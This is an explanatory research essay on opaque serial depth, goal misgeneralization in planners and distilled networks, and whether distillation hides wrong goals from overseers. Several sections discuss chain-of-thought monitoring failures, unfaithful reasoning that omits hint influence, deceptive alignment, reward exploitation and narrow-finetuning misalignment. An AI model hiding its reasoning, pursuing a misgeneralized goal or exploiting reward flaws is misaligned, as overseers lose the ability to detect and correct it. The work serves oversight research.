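A time horizon can be measured only after a model has been trained. In *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026) propose a measure based on the network's design. Opaque serial depth is the length of the longest chain of calculations, each depending on the one before, that the system can perform without producing something a person can read.

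A network's depth is the number of operations on the longest path through the shallowest circuit of reasonable size that computes the same function. The circuit is made of elementary operations with at most two inputs each. For example, four numbers can be added in two rounds, by adding two pairs at the same time and then adding the results, so this sum has a depth of 2. A sum of *n* numbers has a depth of about log₂ *n*.

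Finding the shallowest circuit is usually impractical, but any circuit that computes the function gives an upper bound on the minimum depth. For Google's Gemma 3 models, the bounds are 4,490 operations for the 1-billion-parameter model, 6,206 for 4 billion, 8,754 for 12 billion and 11,662 for 27 billion. These figures are for the longest text each model accepts, but length has little effect, accounting for only 340 of the 11,662 operations in the largest model.

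Writing more tokens does not increase the opaque depth, because each token is readable and the count of hidden steps restarts after it. For a model that reasons in text, a long chain of thought therefore has the same opaque depth as one forward pass.

No Gemma 3 model can perform a chain of dependent operations between two tokens that is longer than its bound. The true minimum may be much lower, and each operation is a single addition or multiplication, so a depth of 11,662 is not comparable to 11,662 steps of reasoning. The measure also does not limit work done in parallel. When testers added 500 counting tokens to Astra's prompts, its accuracy in competition mathematics rose by about 12 percentage points. The extra tokens contained no reasoning, but they let the network do more calculations in parallel while adding almost nothing to its depth.

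Complexity theory gives some reason to expect that limited depth restricts planning. Brown-Cohen and colleagues cite a 1987 result by Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis that implies, under a widely believed conjecture, that low-depth circuits cannot solve the general problem of planning in an environment with states, actions and rewards. This result, like those of Dong and colleagues on shallow networks, concerns the hardest cases, so a network may still plan well in the situations it encounters.

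### What counts as readable

A system's depth depends greatly on which intermediate results count as readable. DiffusionGemma, a Google model, drafts a whole block of text at once and then revises it up to 48 times, passing both tokens and lists of numbers from one revision to the next. In *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?*, Engels, McDougall and colleagues (2026) calculated a depth bound 28.6 times that of the corresponding Gemma 4 model if these intermediate results are unreadable, and 1.1 times if they are readable. When they replaced the lists of numbers with the eight most probable tokens at each position, performance did not fall. This supports the lower figure, at least for this model.

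Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, offer a rule that developers can apply before training. An output counts as readable if the model first learned to produce it by imitating text or other human-readable material, if nobody has since added outputs with no such meaning, and if nobody has modified the model to treat its tokens as code for something else. For a standard transformer with *L* layers, *d* numbers per token and a text of *S* tokens, they give the approximation

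depth ≈ *L* · (4⌈log₂ *d*⌉ + ⌈log₂ *S*⌉ + 17)

where the brackets mean rounding up. With 60 layers, 4,096 numbers per token and 131,072 tokens, this gives 60 × (48 + 17 + 17) = 4,920. Doubling the length of the text adds 60, while doubling the number of layers doubles the depth.

By this definition, no open model that reasons in text has a depth above 17,000. A model that feeds its activations back into itself without turning them into text would have a much greater depth, because the depth of every step would count toward the total. However, a chain of thought counts as readable under this definition even if later training has made it incomprehensible. Sheffield and colleagues accept this limitation so that developers can calculate the depth in advance, and they recommend testing separately how well people can monitor the reasoning.

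Training a language model to do in one forward pass what it used to do in several written steps does not increase its depth. The same holds for a chess program. Every position in AlphaZero's search tree is readable, so its longest stretch of unreadable serial computation is one network evaluation, with or without search. Replacing search or written steps with a single pass leaves the limit on unreadable computation unchanged, but moves more of the decision into that computation.

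Astra shows that this limit predicts ability poorly. According to Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, Astra's computation is less than twice as deep as GPT-4's. Sheffield and colleagues think it may be two or three times as deep as that of OpenAI's models just before Astra, while estimates of Astra's time horizon are at least three times GPT-5.5's. Some reports describe Astra as a looped transformer, which runs the same layers more than once. Subramani suggests that this would help with chains of facts. A standard transformer can't retrieve a fact stored in an early layer if only a later layer computes that the fact is needed, but a looped transformer can retrieve it when the early layer runs again. OpenAI has not confirmed this explanation and attributes the improvement to greater intelligence.

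### The same answers without their reasoning

Answer distillation also removes any explanation of why the teacher gave its answer, which can affect behaviour well outside the task. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues tested this in *Conditional misalignment* (2026), using deliberately wrong answers to trivia questions. Earlier work had found that training a model on narrow bad behaviour, such as writing insecure code, can make it give harmful or deceptive answers on unrelated subjects. One countermeasure is to add an instruction to the training prompts that makes the behaviour acceptable, here by describing the wrong answers as a game. But the bad behaviour may then return whenever the instruction appears.

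The teacher, Qwen3-32B, reasoned before giving each wrong answer. The researchers trained three copies of DeepSeek-V3.1 on 6,000 examples with the reasoning included and three more on the same answers with the reasoning removed. They asked all six models open-ended questions unrelated to trivia, with reasoning switched off. When the prompt repeated the training instruction, the models trained without the reasoning gave misaligned answers 6.3% of the time, compared with 3.1% for the models trained with it. With other instructions, both groups behaved much like the original model.

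Dubiński and colleagues suggest that the reasoning gave the student a harmless explanation for the wrong answers, such as that the user had asked for them. Without the reasoning, the student has to infer an explanation, and may infer a worse one. The effect was weaker when they trained Qwen3-32B instead.

They also compare these figures with 18.4% for models trained on answers that the teacher had given without reasoning. That larger drop is harder to interpret because the answers were different, and because the examples with the reasoning removed still contained the empty markers that normally surround it. The comparison between 6.3% and 3.1% isolates the effect of the reasoning, but it rests on only three training runs of each kind.

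The experiment also doesn't show how the same trained model would have behaved with reasoning on, because the researchers switched it off in every test. Ariel and colleagues compared models with and without reasoning, but measured only accuracy. Comparing behavior in the two modes is becoming harder because the flagship models of three leading developers no longer accept requests with reasoning switched off. Testers have to tell these models not to reason and then check the reported number of reasoning tokens, as they did with Astra. The instruction may change how the model behaves.

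## Goal misgeneralization in planners and in distilled networks

The agent in the corridor learned the right goal, and its values became outdated only when the reward changed. An agent can also learn the wrong goal even if the reward never changes. If two outcomes always occur together in training, the agent can't tell from the rewards which one matters. If the outcomes later occur separately, the agent may skilfully pursue the wrong one. Search at deployment can correct this or make it worse, depending on which part of the system contains the wrong goal.

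### A definition and its tests

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch et al., 2022) defines goal misgeneralization for an agent that was trained on a reward R and now faces situations unlike those in training. The agent's goal has misgeneralized if it earns little of R but still acts capably, as though it were maximising some other reward R′.

To make "capably" precise, they compare two explanations for the agent's path τ. Either an agent is pursuing some reward R, or a "device" *d* is following a fixed rule without any goal.

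p_agent(τ) = Σ p(τ | R) · η(R), summed over possible rewards

p_device(τ) = Σ p(τ | *d*) · η(*d*), summed over possible devices

Here η is the prior probability of each reward or device. A failure counts as goal misgeneralization if the reward is low and p_agent is on average larger than p_device. Langosco and colleagues tested this definition on artificial paths through a 20×20 grid. A path that led straight to the goal's old location had a more than 99.9% probability of coming from an agent, compared with 7% for a path that wandered at random until it met a memorised route. The sums quickly become impossible to compute in larger environments, so in practice researchers judge by watching what the agent does.

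In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) also require that the system be capable of the intended task in the new situation, meaning that a little extra tuning would make it perform the task well. Otherwise, they call the failure incompetence. Under their definition, the system must behave consistently with a goal but need not represent one internally.

In one of their examples, an agent has to visit coloured spheres in a particular order. In training it could follow an expert bot that knew the order. When the researchers turned the agent's view upside down, it got stuck, which is incompetence. When they replaced the expert with a bot that visited the spheres in a wrong order, the agent followed that bot around the obstacles and kept collecting penalties, although it could observe them and would have done better by standing still.

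A badly specified reward can also lead to unwanted behaviour, but in that case the agent scores highly on its training reward, while an agent with a misgeneralized goal scores poorly on it.

According to Langosco and colleagues, goal misgeneralization requires training varied enough for the agent to learn robust skills, and a proxy that correlates with the reward during training but not afterwards. Most real tasks probably meet both conditions. Whether an agent learns the proxy then depends mainly on what its network and training algorithm pick up most easily. Proxies are often simpler than the intended goal, or occur more frequently.

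### CoinRun

The standard demonstration uses CoinRun, a video game in which the player starts on the left and dodges enemies and obstacles to reach a coin worth 10 points. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent for 200 million steps on 100,000 generated levels, all with the coin at the far right, next to a wall. When they then put the coin in random places, the agent generally ran past it to the end of the level.

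The agent still picks up many coins because they are in its way. *CoinRun* (Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues, 2023) repeated the experiment and tested the trained agent on 50,000 levels. It got the coin in 59.1% of them, while a program that just moved or jumped to the right at random got it in 55.5%. The trained agent may have done slightly better only because it was better at staying alive. In one level it passed the coin and kept jumping against the right-hand wall.

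Shah and colleagues made the coin invisible in their own version, and their agent's score hardly changed. Langosco and colleagues' agent missed the coin somewhat less often than they would expect if it could not see the coin, so it may not have ignored the coin completely.

Placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels greatly reduced goal misgeneralization. In Shah and colleagues' version, varying the coin's position within the rightmost fifth of each level was enough for the agent to find coins elsewhere too.

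### The critic and the actor learned different goals

Langosco and colleagues trained their agent with an actor-critic method. The actor is the policy, and the critic is a value function whose estimates guide the actor's training. They recorded the critic's estimates for 950 images from different stages of CoinRun levels, with and without a visible coin. The estimates were much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and the coin made no discernible difference.

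They then made the end wall passable. An agent maximizing the critic's estimate would have stayed at the wall, but this one went through it all 114 times it got there. The actor had apparently learned to move right, while the critic had learned to assign high value to being at the wall, although the two shared most of their network.

This disagreement matters for network-only play because an operator can choose moves with either the policy or the value function. With this network, playing the policy's first choice would send the agent through the wall, while choosing the next position with the highest value should make it stop there. However, neither part learned from a search, and a policy and value function distilled from the same search might agree more closely.

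### Where a wrong goal can sit

In a planner with learned parts, a wrong goal can be in the reward term, the leaf evaluation or the policy that proposes moves.

The reward term assigns a reward to each predicted step. The rules of chess supply this term, but MuZero and PlaNet learn it. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2022) uses PlaNet as an example of a system whose goals are easy to locate, because it has a separate reward model. A single network trained without a model might also represent outcomes and plans, but only implicitly in its weights and activations.

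Leaf evaluations are especially prone to this problem because a value function doesn't separate ends from means. In another of Langosco and colleagues' games, the agent earns rewards only for opening chests, and each chest uses up a key. The training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, and the test mazes reversed that ratio. During testing, the agent went out of its way to collect every key before opening the last chests, though half the keys were useless. A high value for each extra key would have been correct in training, since nearly every key led to a chest. A search that counted only opened chests could reveal that the spare keys earn no reward.

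A wrong goal in the policy affects which futures the search examines. Even if the rewards and values are correct, the search can't choose a line of play that the policy never proposes.

In a distilled network these parts are no longer separate, and there may be more than one goal. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023) examines a network that Langosco and colleagues had trained to find cheese in the top right corner of a maze. The paper reports that when the cheese is elsewhere, the network sometimes heads for the cheese and sometimes for the corner.

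*localizing goal misgeneralization in a maze solving policy*, a blog post, traces part of the network's goal misgeneralization to individual channels in its last convolutional layer. In mazes like those in training, high activity in one channel meant that the path to the cheese almost certainly led up. In other mazes, high activity still made the mouse go up about 95% of the time, but this usually took it away from the cheese. In mazes with the cheese in the bottom right corner, modifying this channel raised the mouse's success rate from 40% to 52%. Many other channels also carry the information, so the problem can't be repaired in one place.

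Using search in training does not prevent goal misgeneralization. Suppose a network were trained on moves from a search that played the original CoinRun levels with the true reward, which is for reaching the coin. The coin was always next to the wall, so a search with a reward for reaching the wall would have chosen nearly the same moves. The network could therefore learn to run to the wall instead of the coin.

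### Five steps to a coin

A calculation shows when search at deployment would help. An agent stands on flat ground with a coin 5 steps to its left and the end wall 20 steps to its right. Reaching the coin gives a reward of 10 and ends the level, and each step multiplies the reward by 0.99. In training the coin was always at the wall, so the learned value of a position is 10 × 0.99ᵈ, where *d* is the number of steps to the wall.

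If the agent compares next positions, it goes right, because a step right is worth 10 × 0.99²⁰ = 8.18, while a step left takes it further from the wall and is worth 10 × 0.99²² = 8.02. If it runs a five-step search with the true reward, the search reaches the coin, which is worth 10 × 0.99⁵ = 9.51, so the agent goes left.

| Way of choosing | Reward used | Coin's distance | Left | Right | Choice |
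|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comparing next positions | None within reach | 5 | 8.02 | 8.18 | Right |
| 5-step search | Coin | 5 | 9.51 | 8.18 | Left |
| 5-step search | Coin | 8 | 8.02 | 8.18 | Right |
| 8-step search | Coin | 8 | 9.23 | 8.18 | Left |
| 5-step search | Wall | 5 | 8.02 | 8.18 | Right |
| 20-step search | Wall | 5 | 8.02 | 8.18 | Right |

When the coin is 8 steps away, a five-step search cannot reach it and depends entirely on leaf values, which all favour the wall. KataGo's search had the same limit with rings of stones.

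The table assumes that the search tries every sequence of moves, but a practical search relies on the policy to narrow them down. *Q-Learning With World Models* (2026), for example, describes a tree search that draws a fixed number of candidate actions from the policy at each predicted state. If a policy that has learned to run right gives "left" a 5% chance, eight candidates include it 34% of the time. Reaching the coin takes five left moves in a row, and the chance that "left" is among the candidates at all five steps is about 0.4%. MCTS eventually tries unlikely moves, but it may take a great many simulations to follow five in a row.

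### When the reward model is wrong

In the last two rows of the table, the search uses a learned reward model that assigns reward at the wall. Searching four times as deep doesn't change the choice, because the search results now agree with the value function's estimates.

It can also make the agent better at getting to the wall. Ngo and colleagues describe a planner with a learned transition model, which predicts the next state, and a learned reward model. Improving the transition model would normally make the planner more capable in new situations. But if the reward model is systematically biased, the planner only gets better at pursuing the wrong goal.

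Suppose there is a pit in front of the wall. An agent whose values depend only on distance to the wall walks into the pit, while an agent with a good transition model finds the jump and reaches the wall every time. Search could even reduce the number of coins the agent collects. CoinRun agents pick up more than half the coins by accident, but if a planner's model has learned that touching a coin ends the level, and its reward model gives reward only at the wall, the search will look for a way around any coin in its path.

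Search also tends to exploit errors in whatever it maximises. *An Invitation to Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023), a tutorial, warns that tree search will exploit any inaccuracy in the model. *Quo Vadis, World Modeling?* (2026) similarly says that agents rewarded by a learned model have an incentive to exploit its blind spots. For the same reason, the move that search rates highest tends to be worse than its estimated value.

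A reward model trained on the original CoinRun levels would have learned from the same data as the value function, and nothing in that data indicates whether the reward comes from reaching the coin or the wall. Searching with that reward model would help only if it happened to generalize better than the value function. AlphaZero has less of this problem than MuZero because its search can reach actual game results.

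### When search corrects a wrong goal

Search can correct a misgeneralized goal only if the reward term is right in the new situation and the model predicts that situation accurately. The search must also examine a sequence of actions that reaches the true reward, and that reward must outweigh the wrong leaf values on other sequences.

Accurate world models are hard to learn. *AnyGoal* (2026) tests learned world models on new goals in familiar environments. A model trained on the task Push-T did poorly on Avoid-T, although Avoid-T needs only simple navigation and each of its states and actions was individually familiar. The models consistently failed on new combinations of familiar states and actions, which new goals often produce.

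No published experiment seems to have compared how an agent with a misgeneralized goal behaves with and without search. The closest is probably *Improving Robustness of AlphaZero Algorithms to Test-Time Environment Changes* (Tamassia and Böhmer, 2025), which trained AlphaZero agents to cross an 8×8 maze with two walls, each with a hole at one end, and then moved the holes. The goal stayed in the same corner, so this was not goal misgeneralization. But the agents had outdated values and policies, while their search had the true reward and a correct model of the new maze.

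Standard AlphaZero failed when both holes moved to the opposite ends, even with a fairly large number of simulations. Ignoring the policy network helped slightly in some of the easier mazes. The search struggles because the old value estimates still steer it toward where the hole used to be. Bumping into the wall carries no penalty, so only the discount of 0.95 per step lowers a route's estimated value, and it takes 14 bumps in a row to halve it.

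Tamassia and Böhmer got the search to work with three changes:

- It always follows the highest estimated value, without a bonus for exploring, so the tree grows deeper.
- It keeps the relevant part of the tree from one move to the next.
- It cuts off any line that returns to a position it has already visited.

With all three changes, the agent was close to optimal even with few simulations. The third mattered most. Without it, performance fell to almost zero at every budget tested, and in one example a tree of 512 nodes never got past the obstacle. So a search with the right reward and model can still fail to correct the network's errors if those errors determine where it runs its simulations.

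If the operator switches the search off, the agent in the coin example goes right again, unless someone has first trained the network on the search's choices in levels with the coin in different places.

### Remedies in training

The simplest remedy is to train on situations that separate the intended goal from the proxy, as the 2% of levels with randomly placed coins did. However, it is hard to know in advance which situations will do this.

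*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) proposes a method that automatically finds training levels that separate the intended goal from a proxy. The paper first shows why ordinary training can miss the problem. Suppose returns range from 0 to 1, and a share α of the training levels separates the two goals. An agent that pursues the proxy gets the best possible return on the other levels, so its average return is at most α below the best. If α is 1%, the agent loses at most 0.01, and training may well stop before removing so small a loss.

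Their alternative uses regret, which is how far a policy π falls short of the best possible policy on a level θ:

G(π; θ) = max V(π′; θ) − V(π; θ), with the maximum over all policies π′

An adversary selects the levels where the agent's regret is highest, and the agent trains on those. If the agent ignores the cheese and runs to the corner, its regret is high on levels where the cheese is elsewhere, so the adversary keeps choosing them. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that a policy whose worst-case regret is within ε of the lowest possible also gets within ε of the best return on any mix of the levels. The guarantee covers only levels that the adversary can choose.

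The experiments used three grid worlds. The cheese was usually in a corner in the first and on a dish in the second, and the third was a version of the keys and chests game. Ordinary training succeeded only when about 10% of levels separated the goals in the first and third worlds, and about 1% in the second. In the first world, all the regret-based methods succeeded with 1%. The strongest method, which also edits levels and uses the best possible return for each, was robust in all three worlds even when only one level in 100,000 separated the goals.

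The best possible return, which is needed to calculate regret, is usually unknown. Abdel Sadek and colleagues estimate it as the highest return the agent has achieved on that level. This works badly with keys and chests, because an agent rarely gets a high return by luck when chests are scarce, so its estimated regret is small. With this estimate, the level-editing method did worse than ordinary training. A search with the true reward might provide a better estimate, since it can find a good solution that the network has never played. The difference between the search's return and the network's would point to levels where the network has learned something wrong. The researchers did not test this, and none of their agents used search.

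The method also needs a correct reward on the unusual levels, and designers may not have one. Two earlier remedies don't need one. Armstrong and colleagues' agent looked at 50 unrewarded levels with the coin moved and formed two hypotheses about the reward, roughly "get the coin" and "get to the right". After a person picked the correct hypothesis and the agent trained on it, the agent got the coin in 71.7% of levels. When it pursued the average of both hypotheses instead, with no person choosing, it got the coin in 65.4%.

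Nait El Barj and Sautory (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning from LLM Feedback to Counteract Goal Misgeneralization*, had GPT-4 compare pairs of paths through mazes and trained a reward model on its preferences. During training, the cheese was in a region of varying size in the top right corner. Their method improved the agent's performance in new mazes for seven of the ten region sizes. It did not help when the cheese was always in the same place, and in that case the further training used mazes where the corner and the cheese were still indistinguishable.

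*Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a thesis, proposes a check specifically for planners that set their own intermediate targets. It adds an estimator that predicts whether the agent can reach a proposed target and rejects those the agent can't. The thesis argues that this reduces goal misgeneralization by making the planner less likely to favour problematic targets. The check should help with targets that don't exist or that the agent can't reach, but it wouldn't reject the wall in CoinRun, which is easy to reach.

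## Whether amortization hides misgeneralized goals from overseers

When Langosco and colleagues moved the coin, their agent's wrong goal became obvious, but overseers rarely know in advance which object to move. If a developer trains a system with search and then deploys only the network, overseers may have fewer ways to notice that the network has learned the wrong goal.

The word "hide" has several senses here. The goal may not appear anywhere that a person can read it, or ordinary tests may fail to reveal it. A system might also conceal its goal on purpose. Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, call this deceptive alignment. A deceptive system understands the training objective and acts on it for the sake of some other goal. The argument about amortization concerns only unreadable goals and goals that tests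 miss, so it also applies to systems far too simple to deceive anyone. It has four premises:

1. In training, the intended goal and the learned goal lead to the same behaviour.
2. A search at deployment gives overseers things to inspect: a reward term, the futures it considered and the values at its leaves.
3. Distillation discards these.
4. Overseers can't recover anything equally informative from the network or its behaviour.

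### Two goals that fit the same training

Hubinger and colleagues imagine an agent that learns to reach doors in mazes where every door is red. "Reach a door" and "reach something red" earn the same reward in those mazes and lead to different behaviour only in a maze with blue doors or other red objects. The original CoinRun levels have the same problem. Training can distinguish the goals if enough levels reward them differently, and in CoinRun 2% of levels were enough to remove most of the problem.

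Sometimes the training data distinguish two goals even though behaviour doesn't. In another of their examples, pressing a button always turns on a lamp ten seconds later, nothing else turns it on, and the reward depends on the lamp. An agent that values pressing the button behaves exactly like one that values light, so training that selects agents by their behaviour can't favour one over the other. But the reward arrives with the light, so a model that predicted the reward at the moment of the press would be wrong every time.

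Hubinger and colleagues suggest combining a hand-written search with a separate model trained to predict the reward. Training then corrects a wrong prediction even if it leads to the right action. They caution that the data still don't determine what the model predicts in unfamiliar situations. In CoinRun, the timing of the reward would barely help show whether it comes from the coin or the wall, because the agent reaches both at almost the same moment.

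If the developer distils the button-and-lamp planner into a policy network, the ambiguity returns, because the student's training data contain only button presses. Training the student on the planner's state values as well would provide some evidence of the planner's goal, since those values keep rising until the lamp comes on.

### What a search leaves to inspect

An overseer can inspect a lot in AlphaZero's chess search. The reward is the result of the game, every node in the tree is a legal position, and every leaf has a value. In the coin example, a five-step search with the true reward would record five steps to the left, ending in a reward of 10. A longer search with a wrong reward model would show a reward at a wall with no coin near it, which would be a very clear sign of a wrong goal.

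Leaf values are much less informative. When the coin is eight steps away, the record of the five-step search shows only that positions nearer the wall scored higher. It doesn't include reasons for the scores, so the overseer would need to suspect already that the agent was aiming for the wall. In the games KataGo lost to the ring attack, its search records would have misled an overseer, because most leaves showed KataGo winning.

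MuZero's tree is even harder to read because its nodes are learned internal states instead of positions. An overseer could read the actions along each line and the reward MuZero predicts at each step, but could not see what the resulting situation would look like.

Search can also hide defects. In *Policy-Value Alignment and Robustness in Search-based Multi-Agent Learning*, Grupen, Hanlon and colleagues (2023) trained AlphaZero on tic-tac-toe, a 4×4 version of it, and Connect Four. All three games are solved, so they could compare the value network's estimates with the true outcomes. In tic-tac-toe they checked every legal position. AlphaZero soon played perfectly, yet its value network gave confident but wrong estimates for some positions, mostly ones rarely or never visited in training. In some of these positions, the policy chose the winning move while the value network predicted a loss.

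AlphaZero's loss does not require its policy and value estimates to agree. With search on, the program's results did not reveal the errors in its value estimates. Those errors would matter more if an operator turned search off and chose moves by comparing the estimated values of the next positions. However, the games were small, and the errors were about who would win, not about the program's goal.

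The premise is therefore most convincing when people wrote the reward and the model, and the search reaches real outcomes. It is weakest when the decision depends mostly on learned leaf values, as it usually does in long games.

### Written reasoning as a record

The closest thing language models have to a search tree is the chain of thought, which is much easier to read but may leave out what determined the answer.

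In a common test, researchers add a hint to a multiple-choice question, such as a remark that an expert favours option C. If the hint changes the model's answer, they check whether its reasoning mentions the hint. According to Young's *Lie to Me* (2026), Chen and colleagues ran this test in 2025 and found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. Young repeated the test with 12 open-weight models and 498 questions. The models' rates ranged from 39.7% to 89.9%, and differences in training and model family predicted them better than size did. Three automatic classifiers scoring the same replies gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart.

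Young also searched the replies for words that acknowledge the hint. These words appeared in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only 28.6% of the final answers. An overseer who sees only the answer would miss most of these acknowledgments, which supports the argument that removing visible reasoning removes useful evidence.

*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) objects to this kind of test, arguing that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint, so a check for particular words may be misleading. An explanation can leave out one influence and still describe the other steps correctly. That is a fair defence of the reasoning as an explanation, but such an explanation is little help to an overseer if the influence it leaves out is a wrong goal.

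Practical evidence also supports reading the reasoning. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) reports that models that exploit flaws in their reward or manipulate data often say so explicitly in their reasoning. One explanation for the mixed results is that models need written reasoning only for hard tasks. On an easy question, the model may settle on an answer in a single pass and then write a justification for it.

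Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues (2026), in *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary*, tested this explanation on questions where the model had less than a 1% chance of giving the target answer without reasoning. They compared how often it gave that answer with and without a particular fact in the prompt. If *p*₁ is the rate with the fact and *p*₀ the rate without it, then the share of these answers that depended on the fact is at least

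R = (*p*₁ − *p*₀) / *p*₁

If the rates are 50% and 40%, for example, the fact influenced at least 20% of the answers. In a difficult medical-diagnosis task, the patient's sex influenced at least 19% of the correct answers that required reasoning, and a clinical attribute influenced at least 24%. The reasoning almost never mentioned either influence.

Bürger and colleagues suggest that a fact can bias the reasoning without requiring separate steps. They expect monitoring to become reliable when the model must spend many consecutive passes on what the monitor is looking for. A wrong goal that requires an elaborate plan would then probably show up in the text, while a slight preference for one kind of answer might not.

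Even when the relevant information is present, a monitor may fail to use it. In *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) asked a panel of three language models to label other models' analyses of code security as correct, partially correct or incorrect. The panel was given the code and the reference answer. On analyses by a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, it was right 42% of the time, whereas always choosing "correct" would have scored 53%. Across all three models it judged, the panel labelled only 4 of 34 incorrect analyses "incorrect".

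According to the analysis in one case, null characters in the text would make a program reserve too little memory. This is wrong because the functions that copy the text stop at the same null character as the function that measures it. All three judges accepted the analysis, but two human experts rejected it. Reading a chain of thought takes expertise as well as access, and reading a search tree presumably does too.

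### What distillation throws away

A network running alone produces no search tree, so it leaves no record of what it considered for each new decision. But the developer can keep the search program and the reward, along with the data AlphaZero's training generates on the share of search visits each move received in every position it plays. The network also still outputs a value. In chess, anyone with enough computing power could rerun the search on any position the deployed network had faced.

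The stored records describe the teacher, however. If a student distilled from a coin-seeking search learned to run to the wall instead, the records would still accurately show the search collecting coins. The overseer could judge the student against them, but they would not reveal the student's goal. They also become less relevant if the developer keeps training the student after distillation.

Some systems never had a teacher that overseers could read. Q-learning without search produces no search tree to store, and if a planner uses a learned reward model, its reward term is itself a neural network. A company that distils a language model may also have access only to the teacher's answers.

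Language models can also lose their written reasoning gradually. In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026) trained OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS-120B to solve problems with shorter reasoning. Another model then scored the reasoning from 0 to 4 for how completely it covered the steps to the answer and how easily a person could read it. The table combines both into one score.

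| Benchmark | Before | After 100 training steps | After 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | 3.794 | 3.617 | 3.480 |
| AIME (mathematics) | 3.869 | 3.734 | 3.628 |
| MMLU-Pro (general) | 3.958 | 3.910 | 3.872 |

The scores fell slightly on all three benchmarks. Anwar and colleagues then trained the model to make its reasoning more informative about its output. On the science questions, this recovered 56.3% of the loss and kept 80.2% of the token savings. Shorter reasoning is not always harder to monitor. Engels and colleagues found DiffusionGemma about as easy to monitor as the corresponding Gemma model, although it wrote less reasoning on every test. All of these models still wrote out some reasoning, so the results are only weak evidence about full answer distillation.

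### Running the search offline

The most direct way to check a distilled network is to run the old search on a sample of its decisions and compare the results. Software engineers call this differential testing. *Uncovering Systemic and Environment Errors in Autonomous Systems Using Differential Testing* (2025) describes using a search-based planner as the reference for a trained agent. The planner doesn't need the agent's internal model, but it must be able to observe where a sequence of actions leads. The method spreads its test situations evenly by dividing the range of each attribute into bins.

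The reference can also be another trained agent. *Learning from the Test* (2026) compares a policy with a "challenger" agent trained in three different ways. The best of these found an average of about 2,500 optimality problems per environment. In Mountain Car, the count ranged from 1,243 to 3,752 depending on the training method. The policy's real weaknesses were the same in each comparison, so a low count may simply mean that the reference is poor.

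Tree search used as a reference has the same limitation. If the coin is eight steps away, an agent using a five-step search with the network's own leaf values also runs to the wall, so the comparison shows no disagreement. The audit needs a search deep enough to reach real outcomes, or leaf values from a different source. Because the audit runs offline, it can use far more simulations than a live system could.

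The network and the search also often disagree when nothing is wrong with the network's goal, as the first Hex network and its teacher did. An auditor should so count only the cases where the search rates the network's move much worse than the search's own, and then look for a pattern. If the network repeatedly runs past coins towards walls, it has probably learned the wrong goal. But a pattern can also be misleading. When Leela's network overrides a solution, it consistently prefers safe moves, even though it still plays to win.

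If the audit finds no serious disagreement, simple probability limits how often one can occur. Suppose the true rate is *p* and the auditor draws *n* independent cases. The chance of seeing no disagreement is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. After 3,000 clean cases, the auditor can be 95% confident that the rate is below one in a thousand. A single disagreement raises the limit to about 4.7/*n*.

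Such an audit can take much less computation than searching every decision. Suppose a network makes a billion decisions and the auditor checks three million of them with 800 simulations each. This takes 0.3% of the computation of a full search. If the auditor finds no serious errors, the error rate is probably below one in a million, which still allows up to 1,000 serious errors in the billion decisions.

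The limit applies only to situations like those in the sample. Clean results on 3,000 CoinRun levels with the coin at the wall don't show how the agent behaves when the coin is somewhere else. If one level in 100,000 separates the two goals, a random sample of 3,000 has only a 3% chance of including one. An auditor can improve the odds by deliberately choosing unusual situations, perhaps with an adversary like the one Abdel Sadek and colleagues used in training. The 3/*n* formula would then no longer give the rate in ordinary use.

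### How control engineers certify a replacement

Control engineers have a similar problem with model-predictive control, whose planning can be too slow for cheap hardware. They replace the planner with a network, but they often need a guarantee that the result is safe. Hertneck, Köhler and colleagues (2018), in *Learning an Approximate Model Predictive Controller with Guarantees*, obtained one in four steps:

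1. They designed a planner that keeps the system stable and within its limits even if every control input is wrong by up to a fixed amount η.
2. They trained a network on the planner's outputs.
3. They ran the network from random starting points and compared its output with the planner's at every state it reached. A run passed if the error never exceeded η.
4. They used Hoeffding's inequality, a general bound on sampling error, to calculate how low the true pass rate could be.

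Hertneck and colleagues tested a network that replaced a planner in controlling a simulated chemical reactor, and 99.87% of 34,980 runs passed. With *p* runs, the true pass rate is at least the measured rate minus √(ln(2/δ) / (2*p*)), where δ is the chance that this bound is wrong. With δ at 1%, the correction is 0.87 percentage points, so they could be 99% confident that the network was safe from at least 99% of starting points. The network took 3 milliseconds per decision, compared with 0.71 seconds for the planner. The whole procedure took about 500 hours on an ordinary PC.

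This guarantee covers starting points drawn in the same way as in the test, here uniformly from all those the planner could handle. Alsmeier, Pfefferkorn and Findeisen (2026), in *Certified Neural Approximation of Robust Nonlinear Model Predictive Control*, replace the random test with a calculation. They use limits on how fast the planner's output and the network's output can change as the state changes, called Lipschitz constants. If these are L₁ and L₂, and the network's error on its training data is at most ε₀, its error at any other state is at most

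(L₁ + L₂) · (distance to the nearest training state) + ε₀

If L₁ is 2, L₂ is 3, ε₀ is 0.01 and the system can tolerate an error of 0.06, every state must have a training state within 0.01. For two state variables between 0 and 1, this takes a grid of 2,500 points if distance means the largest difference in any one variable. For four variables it takes 6.25 million, and for ten about 10¹⁷. The planner's output must also vary smoothly between each state and its nearest training state, which a dense grid does not guarantee.

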